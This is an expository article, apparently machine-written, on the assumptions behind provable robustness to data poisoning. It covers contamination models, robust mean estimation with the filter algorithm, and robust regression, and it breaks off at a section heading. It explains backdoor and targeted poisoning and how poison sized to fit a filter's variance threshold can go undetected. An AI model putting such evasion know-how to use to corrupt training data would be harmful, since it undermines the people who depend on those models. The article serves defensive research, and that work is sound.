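# Assumptions behind provable robustness to data poisoning, and how often they hold

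## What a guarantee against poisoning says, and why it needs assumptions

Data poisoning means altering or adding training examples so that the trained model behaves badly. Any model trained on data from strangers is vulnerable, such as a spam filter trained on messages users report, a shop's model trained on product reviews, or an insurer's model trained on claims. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) note in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker may need only a user account.

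Statisticians have worked on estimation from contaminated data since the 1960s. Learning theorists took up corrupted examples in the 1980s, and security researchers began publishing poisoning attacks on classifiers around 2012. A defender can test a defence against the published attacks, but the range of possible attacks is almost unlimited, and a defence that stops the known ones may fail against a new one. Researchers therefore look for guarantees, which are theorems that bound the harm from every attack their stated assumptions allow. Some of those assumptions concern the clean data and others concern the attacker. If they don't hold, the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees any protection.

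### Training as a game

Steinhardt and colleagues describe poisoning as a game with three moves. First, n examples are drawn independently from the clean distribution, the probability distribution behind the unpoisoned data. Then the attacker, who has seen those examples and knows the learner's algorithm, adds εn examples of its own. Finally, the learner trains a model on all the examples. The model is scored by its expected loss on a fresh example from the clean distribution, so the attack affects only the training data.

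The contamination rate, ε, measures the most an attacker can change. It is usually the attacker's share of the whole training set, but Steinhardt and colleagues count the poison relative to the clean data. The "30% poisoned data" in their experiments therefore makes up 23% of the final training set.

Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge. They cite the old security principle that a system should not depend on secrecy, and add that determined attackers can often reconstruct the details anyway. They let the attacker add examples but not edit existing ones, because systems collect new data all the time, whereas editing stored records requires breaking into the system.

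A standard guarantee for this game is that, for every clean distribution in some family and every attack within some budget, the learner's error stays below some bound with high probability. Suppose the clean data are single numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the learner uses the sample median to estimate the mean. An attacker who may replace 5% of the sample can move the median roughly as far as the 45th or 55th percentile of the clean data, which lie about 0.13 from the centre. So with a large sample the error is at most about 0.13, whatever the attacker does. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves the general version. The argument relies on the attacker's limited budget and on the fact that a normal distribution has its median at its mean. With skewed data, the same reasoning still limits the error in estimating the median, but the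 mean may be somewhere else.

### What the attacker wants

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the average test error. For example, an attacker might feed a spam filter so much mislabelled mail that the company has to switch it off. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning, and Steinhardt and colleagues compare it to a denial-of-service attack. A targeted attack aims to change the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs, such as getting one fraudulent invoice into one inbox while the filter treats all other mail as before. A backdoor attack makes the model fail only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, the filter might let through any message with a certain odd phrase in its footer.

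The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) classifies both targeted and backdoor attacks as attacks on integrity. Neither needs to do visible damage. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) states that targeted attacks are harder to detect because they hardly change overall performance.

The attacker's aim determines which error a useful guarantee has to bound. Suppose a theorem guarantees that poisoning raises test error by less than 2 percentage points. That may be enough for someone worried about indiscriminate attacks. But it permits nearly 200 additional mistakes on 10,000 messages, and it doesn't prevent a targeted attacker from choosing which messages are misclassified. Such a bound doesn't limit backdoor attacks either. Messages with the trigger almost never occur under the clean distribution, so a model can have a very low test error on clean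 data and still misclassify every message that contains the trigger.

### What the attacker may change

Researchers use several contamination models, which differ in whether the attacker can delete examples as well as add them, whether it chooses which examples to corrupt, and how much it has seen before it acts. For example, suppose an insurer estimates the average claim per policy from 1,000 records, with ε = 0.05.

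Under Huber contamination, each record comes from the clean distribution with probability 0.95, and otherwise from a distribution that the attacker chose beforehand. In symbols, the insurer samples from (1 − ε)P + εN, where ε = 0.05, P is the clean distribution and N is the attacker's. If the attacker chooses claims of exactly 10,000, about 50 of the 1,000 records will be these claims, and the rest will be genuine records that the attacker has never seen.

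Under malicious noise, each record independently has a 5% chance of being one the attacker may overwrite. When the attacker overwrites a record, it knows all the earlier records but none of the later ones. If the first 400 claims average 180, it can forge a value close to that average or one that shifts it, but it can't choose which records to forge.

In total-variation contamination, the attacker can remove part of the clean distribution as well as add to it. It may substitute any distribution within total variation distance ε of the clean one, where the distance is the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. With ε = 0.05, it could replace the most expensive 5% of claims with zeros. The attacker is still oblivious, meaning it must choose the new distribution before the insurer draws the sample.

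Strong contamination removes that limit. The attacker reads all 1,000 records, picks any 50, and replaces them with whatever it likes. It might pick the 50 largest claims in the sample. An attacker who chooses after seeing the sample is called adaptive. Learning theorists call this model nasty noise, though in their version the number of corrupted examples usually varies randomly around εn.

A guarantee against strong contamination also holds for the weaker models, apart from that chance variation, so *Introduction to Robust Statistics* states most of its results for strong contamination. How much the adversary's extra power harms the learner depends on the task. For a mean, deletion is the milder threat, because removing a record shifts the average much only if the record was extreme. For classifiers, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*,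 quote the lowest error a deterministic rule can achieve under mild conditions as ε/(1 − ε) with malicious noise and 2ε with nasty noise. At a noise rate of 5%, these are 5.3% and 10%.

With unlimited computing time the gap stays about that size. It can be much larger for algorithms that must run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the learner must cope with every possible distribution of inputs, Blanc and colleagues show how to convert tolerance of malicious noise into tolerance of nasty noise at the same rate, with somewhat more error. If the distribution of inputs is fixed, the tolerable rates can differ by an arbitrarily large factor, provided that a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Their construction hides a key in the labels. A malicious attacker can add an example that contradicts a bit of the key, but the learner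 can then detect that the bit is unreliable. A nasty attacker can overwrite the bit and leave no trace. They concede that the construction is artificial, and it is not known whether any natural learning problem behaves this way. The timing of the attack matters less by itself. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2025) proves that an attacker who sees the sample before corrupting it is no more powerful than one who must choose the corruption in advance, provided that the learner gets a polynomially larger sample.

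### Two clean distributions behind one dataset

No algorithm can guarantee robustness to poisoning without assumptions about the clean data. To see why, let P and Q be two candidates for the clean distribution, each with its own correct answer, such as its mean.

1. Suppose that the attacker, within its budget, can turn P into some distribution Z, and can also turn Q into Z.
2. The learner then sees samples from Z in both cases. Whatever algorithm it runs, its answers follow the same distribution in both.
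3. No answer can be close to both correct ones. Its distances from the two add up to at least the distance between them, so one of its two errors is at least half that distance.
4. In at least one of the two cases, therefore, the learner errs by half the distance or more, with probability at least one half.

A larger sample does not help, since it is only a larger sample from Z.

The attacker's budget determines which pairs of distributions it can merge. An attacker that can add and delete data at rate ε can merge any P and Q within total variation distance 2ε by taking Z to be their even mixture, which is at most ε from each. A Huber attacker can only add data, and can merge P and Q up to a distance of ε/(1 − ε). The same threshold appears in the general lower bound of *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015). Total variation distance never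 exceeds 1, so at ε = 1/2 either attacker can merge any two distributions. This is why nearly all guarantees require the attacker to control less than half the data.

Now suppose the insurer assumes nothing about the size of claims, and consider two possible distributions. Under P, nobody ever claims, so the mean is 0. Under Q, 5% of policies claim an amount a and the rest claim 0, so the mean is 0.05a. If P is the truth, a Huber attacker with ε = 0.05 can insert claims of a, which makes the observed distribution exactly Q. If Q is the truth, the attacker can insert records that follow Q, which leaves the distribution unchanged. The insurer sees the same distribution either way, so its estimate of the mean must be off by at least 0.025a in one of the two cases. That is 250 for a = 10,000 and 250,000 for a = 10 million. Because nothing limits a, no bound on the error can hold.

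Reducing the attacker's budget does not fix this. At ε = 0.001, the attacker can still make P indistinguishable from a distribution that puts probability 0.001 at a, and the error returns to its earlier size if a is fifty times larger.

Poisoning can defeat a learner even when the problem is easy with clean data. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes a family of distributions on the real line in which only one point has positive probability, ε, and that point is the mean. With clean data, the learner can find the mean by drawing samples until a value repeats. An attacker who moves the copies of that value elsewhere removes everything the sample revealed about the mean.

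The insurer needs an assumption that excludes Q. One option is to cap the variance. Q has variance 0.0475a², so a cap would also limit a. With the variance capped at σ², the unavoidable error falls to the order of σ√ε. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) uses a more general property called resilience. A distribution is resilient if deleting any ε-fraction of it moves its mean by at most some amount ρ. If two distributions are within total variation distance ε, deleting an ε-fraction of each can leave the same distribution. If both are resilient, both means lie within ρ of that distribution's mean, and so within 2ρ of each other. The attacker can still keep the learner from telling which of the two it faces, but choosing the wrong one now puts the estimated mean off by at most 2ρ. Q is far from resilient, because deleting the 5% of policies that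 claim reduces its mean to zero.

Some such property is nearly unavoidable. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* shows that if deleting a 2ε-fraction of the clean distribution can move its mean by more than some amount, no algorithm can guarantee an error below half that amount. In one dimension, discarding slightly more than an ε-fraction of the sample at each end and averaging the rest nearly matches this limit.

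Some restrictions on the attacker are also enough on their own, without assumptions about the clean data. If the attacker can change every record but can move them by no more than ε on average, the mean shifts by at most ε whatever the clean data look like, as Zhu and colleagues observe. In classification, an error rate cannot exceed 100%, and learning theorists prove guarantees that hold for every distribution of inputs. These guarantees still assume that a rule from some known class labels every clean example correctly.

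A useful guarantee therefore has to restrict the clean data, the attacker, or both. The restrictions in common use are these:

| Restriction | Concerns | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Tails and variance | Clean data | Rare, huge values that account for much of the mean |
| Class separation | Clean data | Classes so close together that a few plausible examples shift the boundary |
| Number of examples | Attacker | Poisoning beyond a stated fraction or count |
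| Knowledge and timing | Attacker | Attacks fitted to the sample or to the defence |
| Appearance of poison | Attacker | Poisoned examples that a filter cannot tell from clean ones |
| Agreement among participants | Clean data, in distributed training | Honest participants who differ from one another as much as an attacker would |

### Theorems about distributions, certificates for datasets

The results on means hold for every clean distribution in a family, so anyone who uses one has to argue that their own data come from that family. The data are weak evidence for this if an attacker may have edited them. The insurer who sees 50 claims of 10 million cannot tell from them whether the clean distribution has a heavy tail.

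A certificate is a guarantee computed for a particular dataset, model or prediction. Steinhardt and colleagues compute one for defences that discard every example outside a feasible set, the region of examples the defence accepts for training, and then fit a classifier to the rest. Their algorithm takes the clean dataset, the feasible set and ε, and returns an upper limit on the training loss that any attack could cause. To extend this limit approximately to test loss, they assume that loss on the clean training set is close to loss on fresh data, and that discarding outliers hardly changes what the clean data contribute to the model. These assumptions about the clean data are milder than a cap on variance. Because the algorithm needs the clean examples as input, it evaluates a defence on data that somebody already trusts.

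This gives a number for each particular case, and the numbers vary widely. For an idealised defence that knows the true centre of each class, the certificate limits test error to 7% on a set of handwritten ones and sevens, even after an attacker adds 30% poison. On a set of film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

Certificates can also depend on how training proceeds. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers attackers who perturb examples within set limits and attackers who replace up to a fixed number of them. It assumes that both kinds of attacker have full knowledge of the data, the architecture and the parameters at every training step, and that poisoning doesn't change the order of the training examples. A theorem about the median doesn't need the assumption about order, because the median of a sample is the same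 in any order.

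## Bounded and light-tailed data: estimating a mean when some points are poisoned

An insurer with a single column of claims can protect its average by trimming both ends of the sample, but most training data have many columns. An image or a document may become a vector of thousands of numbers, and an attacker can spread the damage thinly across all of them. The mean is about the simplest property of such vectors to estimate, and it matters for training because ordinary training averages many gradient vectors at every step. A method called Sever cleans those gradients with the algorithm described below.

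In what follows, d is the number of coordinates, and the error is the straight-line distance between the estimated mean and the true one.

### Why averages and medians fail in many dimensions

The sample mean has no protection against poisoning. One forged claim of 10 million among 1,000 records raises the average by 10,000. A defender can catch that forgery by discarding points far from all the others, but poison that stays at a normal distance is harder to catch.

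Suppose the clean data come from a normal distribution with 10,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical point lies about √10,000 = 100 from the centre, because the small deviations in each coordinate add up. Now suppose 5% of the training set consists of copies of one point whose value is 1 in every coordinate. That point is also 100 from the centre, so no check on distance can remove it without also removing clean points. Checking each coordinate separately doesn't help either, since 1 is an ordinary value. But the copies move the sample mean by 0.05 in every coordinate, for a total displacement of 0.05 × 100 = 5. In general, when a fraction ε of the data is poisoned this way in d dimensions, the mean moves by ε√d.

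Taking the median of each coordinate separately doesn't help. In each coordinate, the poison pushes the median up to 0.066, the value with 52.6% of the clean data below it. That error is small for one coordinate, but all 10,000 medians move up by the same amount, so the total error is 6.6, which is worse than the sample mean's. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the sample, can also be off by the order of ε√d.

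Statisticians have long known an estimator without this defect, the Tukey median. It is, roughly, a point that is a good median in every direction at once, and for normal data its error is of order ε however many coordinates there are. But it is NP-hard to compute in general, and the known algorithms take time exponential in d. Peter Huber doubted in 1997 that any of the provably robust methods then available could handle a regression with 2,000 rows and 50 columns, as Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) recall in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*.

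In 2016, Lai, Rao and Vempala found a polynomial-time method whose error grows only with the square root of log d. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) removed the dependence on d in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. One of their two algorithms, the filter, became the usual choice in practice.

### How the filter works

A defender doesn't have to find every poisoned point, because those scattered in random directions mostly cancel out in the average. To move the mean, many poisoned points have to lie in the same direction, and this increases the data's variance in that direction.

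If an ε-fraction of the points moves the mean by δ along some direction, those points must lie, on average, δ/ε from the true mean along that direction. Their average squared distance is then at least (δ/ε)², so they add at least ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. With ε = 0.05, moving the mean by 1 requires points that are on average about 20 away, and they add at least 20 to the variance in a direction where the clean data have variance 1.

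In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the variance of each coordinate stays almost exactly 1, so a defender who checks one coordinate at a time finds nothing unusual. The variance is about 476 along the diagonal, which is the direction from the centre to the poison.

The filter searches for such a direction as follows:

1. Compute the sample mean and the covariance matrix, a table from which one can obtain the variance along any direction.
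2. Find the direction of largest variance, which is the matrix's top eigenvector.
3. Compare this variance with the largest value the assumption allows for clean data. If it is not much larger, stop and return the sample mean.
4. Otherwise, project every point onto that direction, and remove or down-weight the points farthest out.
5. Return to step 1 with the points that remain.

Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the rule for step 4 depends on what the defender assumes about tails. If the clean data are normal, the filter finds a distance beyond which the sample contains several times more points than a normal distribution would, and removes everything past it. At least two thirds of the removed points are then poisoned. If the defender assumes only a bounded variance, there is no tail shape to compare with, so the filter randomly removes points from the ε-fraction farthest out, each with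 probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean. On average, this removes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones. The filter always removes the farthest point, so the process must end, and on real datasets it usually does so after a few rounds.

Both rules lose some honest data, so the proof has to show that the loss is small and has little effect on the mean.

### Where the proof uses the assumption

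Diakonikolas and Kane combine what the proof needs from the clean sample into a condition called stability. After the data are rescaled so that the assumed variance is 1, the clean sample is stable if deleting any ε-fraction of its points leaves a set whose mean is within δ of the true mean and whose variance in every direction is within δ²/ε of 1.

Now suppose the filter has stopped, so that the remaining data have variance at most 1 + λ in every direction. Let g be the distance between the mean of the clean points and the mean of the poisoned points among them. Along the line joining those two means, the variance of the whole set is at least

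(1 − ε) × (variance of the clean points) + ε(1 − ε) × g².

Stability keeps the clean variance above 1 − δ²/ε, and the total variance is at most 1 + λ. Subtracting the first bound from the second shows that g² is at most of order (λ + δ²/ε)/ε. The poison moves the mean by εg, so the shift is at most of order δ + √(ελ), wherever the attacker put the poison.

The lower limit on the clean variance matters because poison can go undetected if the variance it adds fits within the gap between the clean data's variance and the threshold. The condition on the mean covers clean points that the attacker deleted or the filter removed by mistake. The filter relies on the upper limit on the clean variance, although the calculation doesn't use it. That limit ensures that excess variance comes from poison, and without it step 4 might remove mainly clean points.

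A large enough random sample is stable with high probability. Sub-Gaussian data with known covariance requires on the order of d/ε² points, and data with bounded covariance requires about d/ε. For d = 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.05, these are 4 million and 200,000 points, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### How the error depends on the tails

The same calculation gives the error rate under each assumption. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the clean data may have almost no variance in some direction. Poison can then contribute variance of up to σ² in that direction without exceeding the limit. Setting δ²/ε = σ² gives a displacement of σ√ε, or about 0.22σ at ε = 0.05.

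If the defender knows the covariance exactly and the tails are sub-Gaussian, the attacker can displace the mean much less. Some displacement is still possible because the attacker can delete clean points. Removing the most extreme 5% of a normal sample lowers its variance from 1 to about 0.76, and poisoned points can bring it back up to 1. In general, this drop in variance is of order ε log(1/ε), so the displacement is of order ε√log(1/ε), or about 0.09 at ε = 0.05. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) prove that the filter achieves both rates, with sample sizes that are optimal up to logarithmic factors.

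The table leaves out constants, so it is better for comparing how the rates fall than for predicting the error in a particular case.

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the error | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Variance exactly 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Variance exactly 1 in every direction, sub-Gaussian tails | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.09 | 0.02 |
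| Normal, variance exactly 1 in every direction | ε | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Efficient algorithms reach the rate for normal data when the attacker can only add points. Under strong contamination, there is evidence that improving on an error of ε√log(1/ε) takes more than polynomial time.

An algorithm that assumes only bounded variance cannot improve on the √ε rate by more than a constant factor. The insurer in the earlier example cannot tell a world without claims from one in which 5% of policies claim an amount a. If the insurer assumes a standard deviation of at most 400, a can be as large as 400/√0.05, or about 1,790, which makes the mean claim about 89. Any estimate is off by at least 45 in one of the two worlds. The filter's guarantee is of order √0.05 × 400, which is also about 89.

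Attackers can come close to this limit in practice. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) presents an attack whose bias matches the theoretical upper bound when there are few dimensions. When there are very many, the filter is too slow to run on whole vectors, and splitting the vectors into chunks brings back the factor of √d.

### Resilience, the property these assumptions share

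Bounded variance and sub-Gaussian tails both ensure that no small group of clean points accounts for much of the mean. In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) assume this property directly and call it resilience. As before, ρ is the most that deleting an ε-fraction of the clean data can move the mean.

They show that resilience limits the tails of the data. The data are resilient exactly when, in every direction, the average of the largest ε-fraction of the projected values is at most ρ(1 − ε)/ε above the mean. At ε = 0.05, this limit is 19ρ. In a normal distribution with variance 1, the largest 5% of values average 2.06 above the mean, so ρ = 2.06/19, or about 0.11. If we know only that the variance is 1, the largest 5% could average as much as 4.36 above the mean, which gives ρ = 0.23. These exact figures are close to the 0.09 and 0.22 in the table.

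Resilience also leads to a simple estimator. Suppose 950 of 1,000 records are clean and resilient. The defender searches for any resilient set of 950 records and reports its mean. This set may include poison, but it shares at least 900 records with the clean set. As with any two resilient distributions that largely overlap, the two means are within 2ρ of each other, where ρ is now the limit on how far the mean can move when 50 of the 950 records (5.3%) are deleted.

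Searching through all the subsets would take exponential time, so this argument shows what is possible but does not give a usable method. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant connect it to the variance-based algorithms by proving that if a set of points is resilient even to the deletion of half its members, then at least half of its points form a core with bounded variance. The theorem holds for ordinary distance and some other measures of error.

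They also find that receiving data in batches helps. Suppose each customer submits k product ratings, either all honest or all forged, and that honest ratings are independent draws from one distribution. The error in the estimated share of each rating is then √k times smaller than if the ratings arrived singly.

### When the assumed variance is too small

The filter compares the data's variance with an assumed value, and a mistake in that value can do harm even without an attacker. Suppose 98% of the insurer's policies claim 80 each, while the other 2% cover clinics and claim 5,000 each. The true mean is about 178 and the variance is about 474,000. The insurer looked mainly at ordinary policies, so it assumes a standard deviation of 200, which is a variance of 40,000. Implementations allow some margin, and the version that Choudhary and colleagues describe tolerates between about 4.5 and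 9 times the assumed variance. The true variance exceeds even the upper limit of 360,000. Because the filter cannot tell a small, distant group of genuine points from a cluster of poison, it removes the clinics and reports a mean of 80.

Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, measured what happens when the threshold is too low. They used 500 points in 500 dimensions. A tenth of the points were poisoned, and the rest came from a normal distribution with variance exactly 1. The standard filter's estimate of the mean was off by 13.49, compared with 2.47 for the plain sample mean, which has no defence against poisoning.

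The assumption about the clean distribution was correct in this test, but the sample was too small. With as many dimensions as points, a clean sample's largest variance is about 4 by chance alone, whereas the standard threshold at ε = 0.1 is 1.69. The filter therefore kept removing honest points until very few were left. Anderson and Phillips added a term for the ratio of dimensions to points, which raises the threshold to about 6, and the error fell to 1.07. Averaging only the 450 or so clean points would give an error of about 1.05. On normal data with no poison, the corrected filter did about as well as the sample mean.

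Data from real models was harder. Anderson and Phillips took 400 sentences in which "field" means farmland and extracted the vectors that four language models assign to the word. They didn't know the covariance of these vectors, so they rescaled the data by an estimate of the average variance. The corrected filter did worse than the sample mean on all four models, even without poison. It failed badly again when they mixed in sentences where "field" means a branch of study. The small number of points doesn't fully explain these failures, because the filter still didn't clearly beat the sample mean on image data with many more points than dimensions.

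A related method, which scores each point across many directions of high variance at once, did much better. Anderson and Phillips made it stop after removing twice the assumed fraction of poison. Its estimate then came close to the mean of the clean vectors on all four language models, but was much worse without the stopping rule in the cases they compared. The rule uses the assumption about the attacker to limit the damage from a wrong assumption about the data. For example, a defender who believes that at most 5% of the points are poisoned has little reason to delete 40% of them. The same rule hardly improved the ordinary filter, so over-deletion was only part of that filter's problem.

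Anderson and Phillips also tested clean data in three equal clusters, with poison nearby. As the contamination rate rose, the filter deteriorated in a way it hadn't with a single normal cluster. They suggest that it may have been deleting an entire clean cluster, but did not confirm this.

### When the assumed variance is too large

If the defender's bound on the standard deviation is too high, the filter can miss poison. Suppose the clean data have a standard deviation of 1 and the defender assumes 10. Poison can then add about 99 units of variance without setting off the filter. At ε = 0.05, this lets it shift the mean by √(0.05 × 99), or about 2.2, compared with 0.22 for a correct bound, so overestimating the standard deviation tenfold makes the possible error about ten times larger.

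Conservative constants in the algorithm have a similar effect. In 2017 Diakonikolas and colleagues reported that a naive implementation of their 2016 algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic cases, because many of its steps were too conservative. They introduced ways to tune the removal threshold empirically, and the results improved greatly.

Overestimating the bound is usually safer than underestimating it, because a bound that is somewhat too high only weakens the guarantee, while one that is too low can leave the defender worse off than with no defence. Anderson and Phillips avoided one published method of estimating the scale of the data because its estimates were often far too low and made the filters fail.

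Choudhary and colleagues propose estimating the bound from a small set of clean examples, and they assume that the attacker knows the bound too. A defender who does this needs some data that are certainly unpoisoned and that include the rare groups in roughly their true proportions. For example, a few hundred trusted policies might contain only a handful of clinics.

### When the tails are heavy

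These methods can still work on heavy-tailed data, because the √ε guarantee requires only a finite variance. Anderson and Phillips tried a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a finite variance but produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution. The corrected filter was more accurate than the average of the clean points alone. Extreme clean points make an ordinary average erratic, and the filter removes some of them along with the poisoned points.

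If the variance is infinite, no finite bound on it is correct. The sample variance tends to keep growing as more data arrive, so with enough data a filter with a fixed threshold will delete honest points. A weaker guarantee is still possible if the average of the distance from the mean raised to the power 1.5 is bounded in every direction. The tail argument for resilience then gives an error of order ε^(1/3), which is about 0.37 at ε = 0.05. Reducing the attacker's budget from 5% to 1% also helps less at this rate, lowering the error only to about 0.22.

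### Doing without a known covariance

The better rates in the table depend on knowing the covariance. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a way to estimate it from poisoned data when the clean data follow a normal distribution. Subtracting points in pairs centres the data on zero but doubles the contamination rate. Each entry of the covariance matrix is then the mean of the product of two coordinates, so estimating the matrix is another robust mean problem.

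That problem requires its own bound on the variance of these products. For a normal distribution, any upper bound on the covariance of the data implies one. The attacker can inflate the sample covariance but cannot shrink it much, so twice the sample covariance is a safe initial upper bound. Robust estimation with this bound gives a tighter one, and repeating the step makes the estimate more accurate. The final relative error is of order ε log(1/ε).

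The method needs on the order of d²/ε² points, rather than d/ε². For 100 coordinates and ε = 0.05, that is 4 million points instead of 40,000, again before constants and logarithms. The method also relies on a relation between second and fourth moments that normal distributions satisfy and many others don't, so the defender must know the distribution's shape, though no longer its covariance. For other distributions whose fourth moments are suitably bounded in terms of the covariance, the same approach gives an error of order √ε.

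Some evidence suggests that the data need not be exactly normal. An earlier study found that the two main directions of variation in genetic data from Europeans reproduce a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues added a small number of corrupted samples, which distorted the map beyond recognition, and then recovered it with their filter. But they chose the corruption themselves, and an attacker who tailored the poison to the filter might do more damage.

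For sub-Gaussian data with unknown covariance, the obstacle was computing time. A small excess of variance no longer reveals poison, so the algorithm has to check higher moments, such as the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, in every direction. This is computationally hard in general, but the sum-of-squares method makes it feasible in some cases. A moment stays within its limit in every direction exactly when a certain polynomial is never negative. Writing the polynomial as a sum of squares proves that it is never negative, and a computer can search for such an expression efficiently.

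For years, defenders using this method had to assume that the clean distribution admits a proof of that kind. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) reports that, without this assumption, the best efficient guarantee for general sub-Gaussian data was of order √ε, no better than for bounded covariance. It then proves that every sub-Gaussian distribution admits such proofs, so the assumption is unnecessary. Speed is still a concern, since in Anderson and Phillips's tests a related method based on convex optimisation took nearly 20 minutes on 500 points in 500 dimensions, while the filter took 0.2 seconds.

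### When half the data or more are poisoned

When the poisoned fraction ε is just below one half, a single estimate is still possible. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives an error of order √log(1/(1 − 2ε)) for sub-Gaussian data, or about two standard deviations at ε = 0.49. Its algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows somewhat faster than any polynomial.

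When the attacker controls most of the data, no single estimate can be reliable. If only 20% of the points are clean, the attacker can arrange the other 80% into four more clusters, each as plausible as the clean one. The defender can still produce a list of order 1/α candidate means, where α is the clean fraction, and guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant prove a version in which the defender picks one candidate at random and is close to the truth with probability at least α/2, or 10% in this example.

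Even the best candidate is less accurate than an estimate made with a clean majority. Under bounded covariance, its error is of order σ/√α, about 2.2σ at α = 0.2, and grows without limit as α approaches zero. For normal data with variance 1, the best possible error is of order √(log(1/α)), about 1.3 at the same α, but the algorithms that approach it are much slower.

The filter needs a change here because the points farthest from the sample mean may be the clean ones. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a multi-filter. When the variance in some direction is too large, it either removes points that are almost certainly poison or splits the data into two overlapping subsets, at least one of which keeps nearly all the clean points. It then repeats this on each subset. A limit on the combined size of the subsets keeps their number from growing too large. Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard (2020), in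 *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering*, present what they call the first practically viable algorithm for clean data with bounded covariance.

*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) gives crowdsourcing as an application, since most respondents may be careless or malicious. Someone still has to choose from the list of candidate means. A company that collects ratings from strangers could choose by comparing the candidates with a few ratings from customers it has verified.

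## Regression and gradient-based training: carrying the assumptions over to models

To price a policy, an insurer predicts its claims from features such as the building's floor area and age. The simplest tool is linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. Training picks the weights and constant that minimise the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap, or residual, between the predicted and actual responses. The attacker can now forge features as well as responses, and one record with extreme features can distort the whole model.

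### Independent features

Chen, Caramanis and Mannor published a provably robust method for linear regression in 2013, and Feng and co-authors published one for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, in 2014. According to *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2016), both methods require independent, sub-Gaussian features whose variance shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of examples. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) describes the assumptions slightly differently, as sub-Gaussian data for both methods and, for Chen's method, XᵀX = I, where X is the table of features with one row per example.

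These descriptions are largely consistent. If XᵀX = I, the squared entries in each column add up to 1, so they average 1/n, and the columns are orthogonal to each other. A defender can rescale any column, so the tiny variance may be mostly a matter of units, but rescaling can't make columns independent.

Independence matters because it lets the defender estimate each weight separately. Ordinary least squares gives the weights (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where y holds the responses. When XᵀX = I, this reduces to Xᵀy, so each weight is the dot product of one column of X with the responses. A dot product is a sum, which a defender can protect by limiting its most extreme terms, much as trimming protects a mean.

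With correlated features, this shortcut gives wrong answers even without an attacker. Suppose the insurer records floor area in both square metres and square feet. After rescaling, the two columns are identical, each gets the full weight, and the predicted effect of floor area is double what it should be. Real datasets contain many milder cases. Jagielski and colleagues used house-price data in which yes-or-no columns stand for categories such as district, and these columns are correlated because a house in one district can't be in another.

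On real data, a reimplementation of Chen's method had a mean squared error as much as 63,087 times that of a model with no defence. The reimplementation could correct for unequal variances but not for correlations, because it left out the robust inversion of the covariance matrix that this would have required.

### Features with a few underlying factors

Liu and colleagues replaced independence with an assumption that suits correlated features, namely that the clean feature table has low rank. This means that k underlying factors, far fewer than the features, determine every row. Property data might come close, since floor area, room count and rebuilding cost tend to rise together. The defender looks for the k-dimensional subspace that contains the clean rows, projects all the data onto it, and fits a regression there that leaves out the largest residuals.

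Liu and colleagues give an exact condition for when the defender can recover the subspace if the features contain no noise. Let n be the number of clean rows, m the number of poisoned rows, and M the largest number of clean rows that fit into a subspace of k − 1 dimensions. Recovery is possible whenever m + M < n. Otherwise, there is an attack against which no algorithm succeeds with probability above one half.

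Suppose 20 of the insurer's 1,000 policies cover clinics, and one factor, the value of medical equipment, is zero for the rest. Then M = 980, and the attacker needs only 20 forged records that vary along some invented factor. The insurer sees two groups of 20 and can't tell which is real. If every factor varied across all the policies, M could be as low as k − 1, and the attacker would need almost as many records as the insurer has. So low rank is not enough, because each factor must also show up in more clean rows than the attacker can forge.

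Noise makes the condition much harder to meet, because the true subspace must then fit all n clean rows more closely than any wrong subspace fits its best n − m of them. As stated, the condition fails once there is some noise and one poisoned row. A subspace tilted very slightly from the true one fits each row almost as well, and its fit can be measured without the noisiest row. A nearly correct subspace might still predict well, but the theorem covers only exact recovery.

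Let r = m/n be the number of poisoned rows per clean row, and let σ² be the variance of the noise in the responses. If the regression step is given the right subspace, the expected squared gap between the learned model's predictions and the true model's is at most of order σ²(1 + √(1/(1 − r)))². The factor multiplying σ² is 4 with no poison and about 4.5 at r = 0.2. Poisoned rows can influence the fit only if their residuals are among the n smallest, and the clean residuals are only about σ in size.

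### Poison among ordinary points

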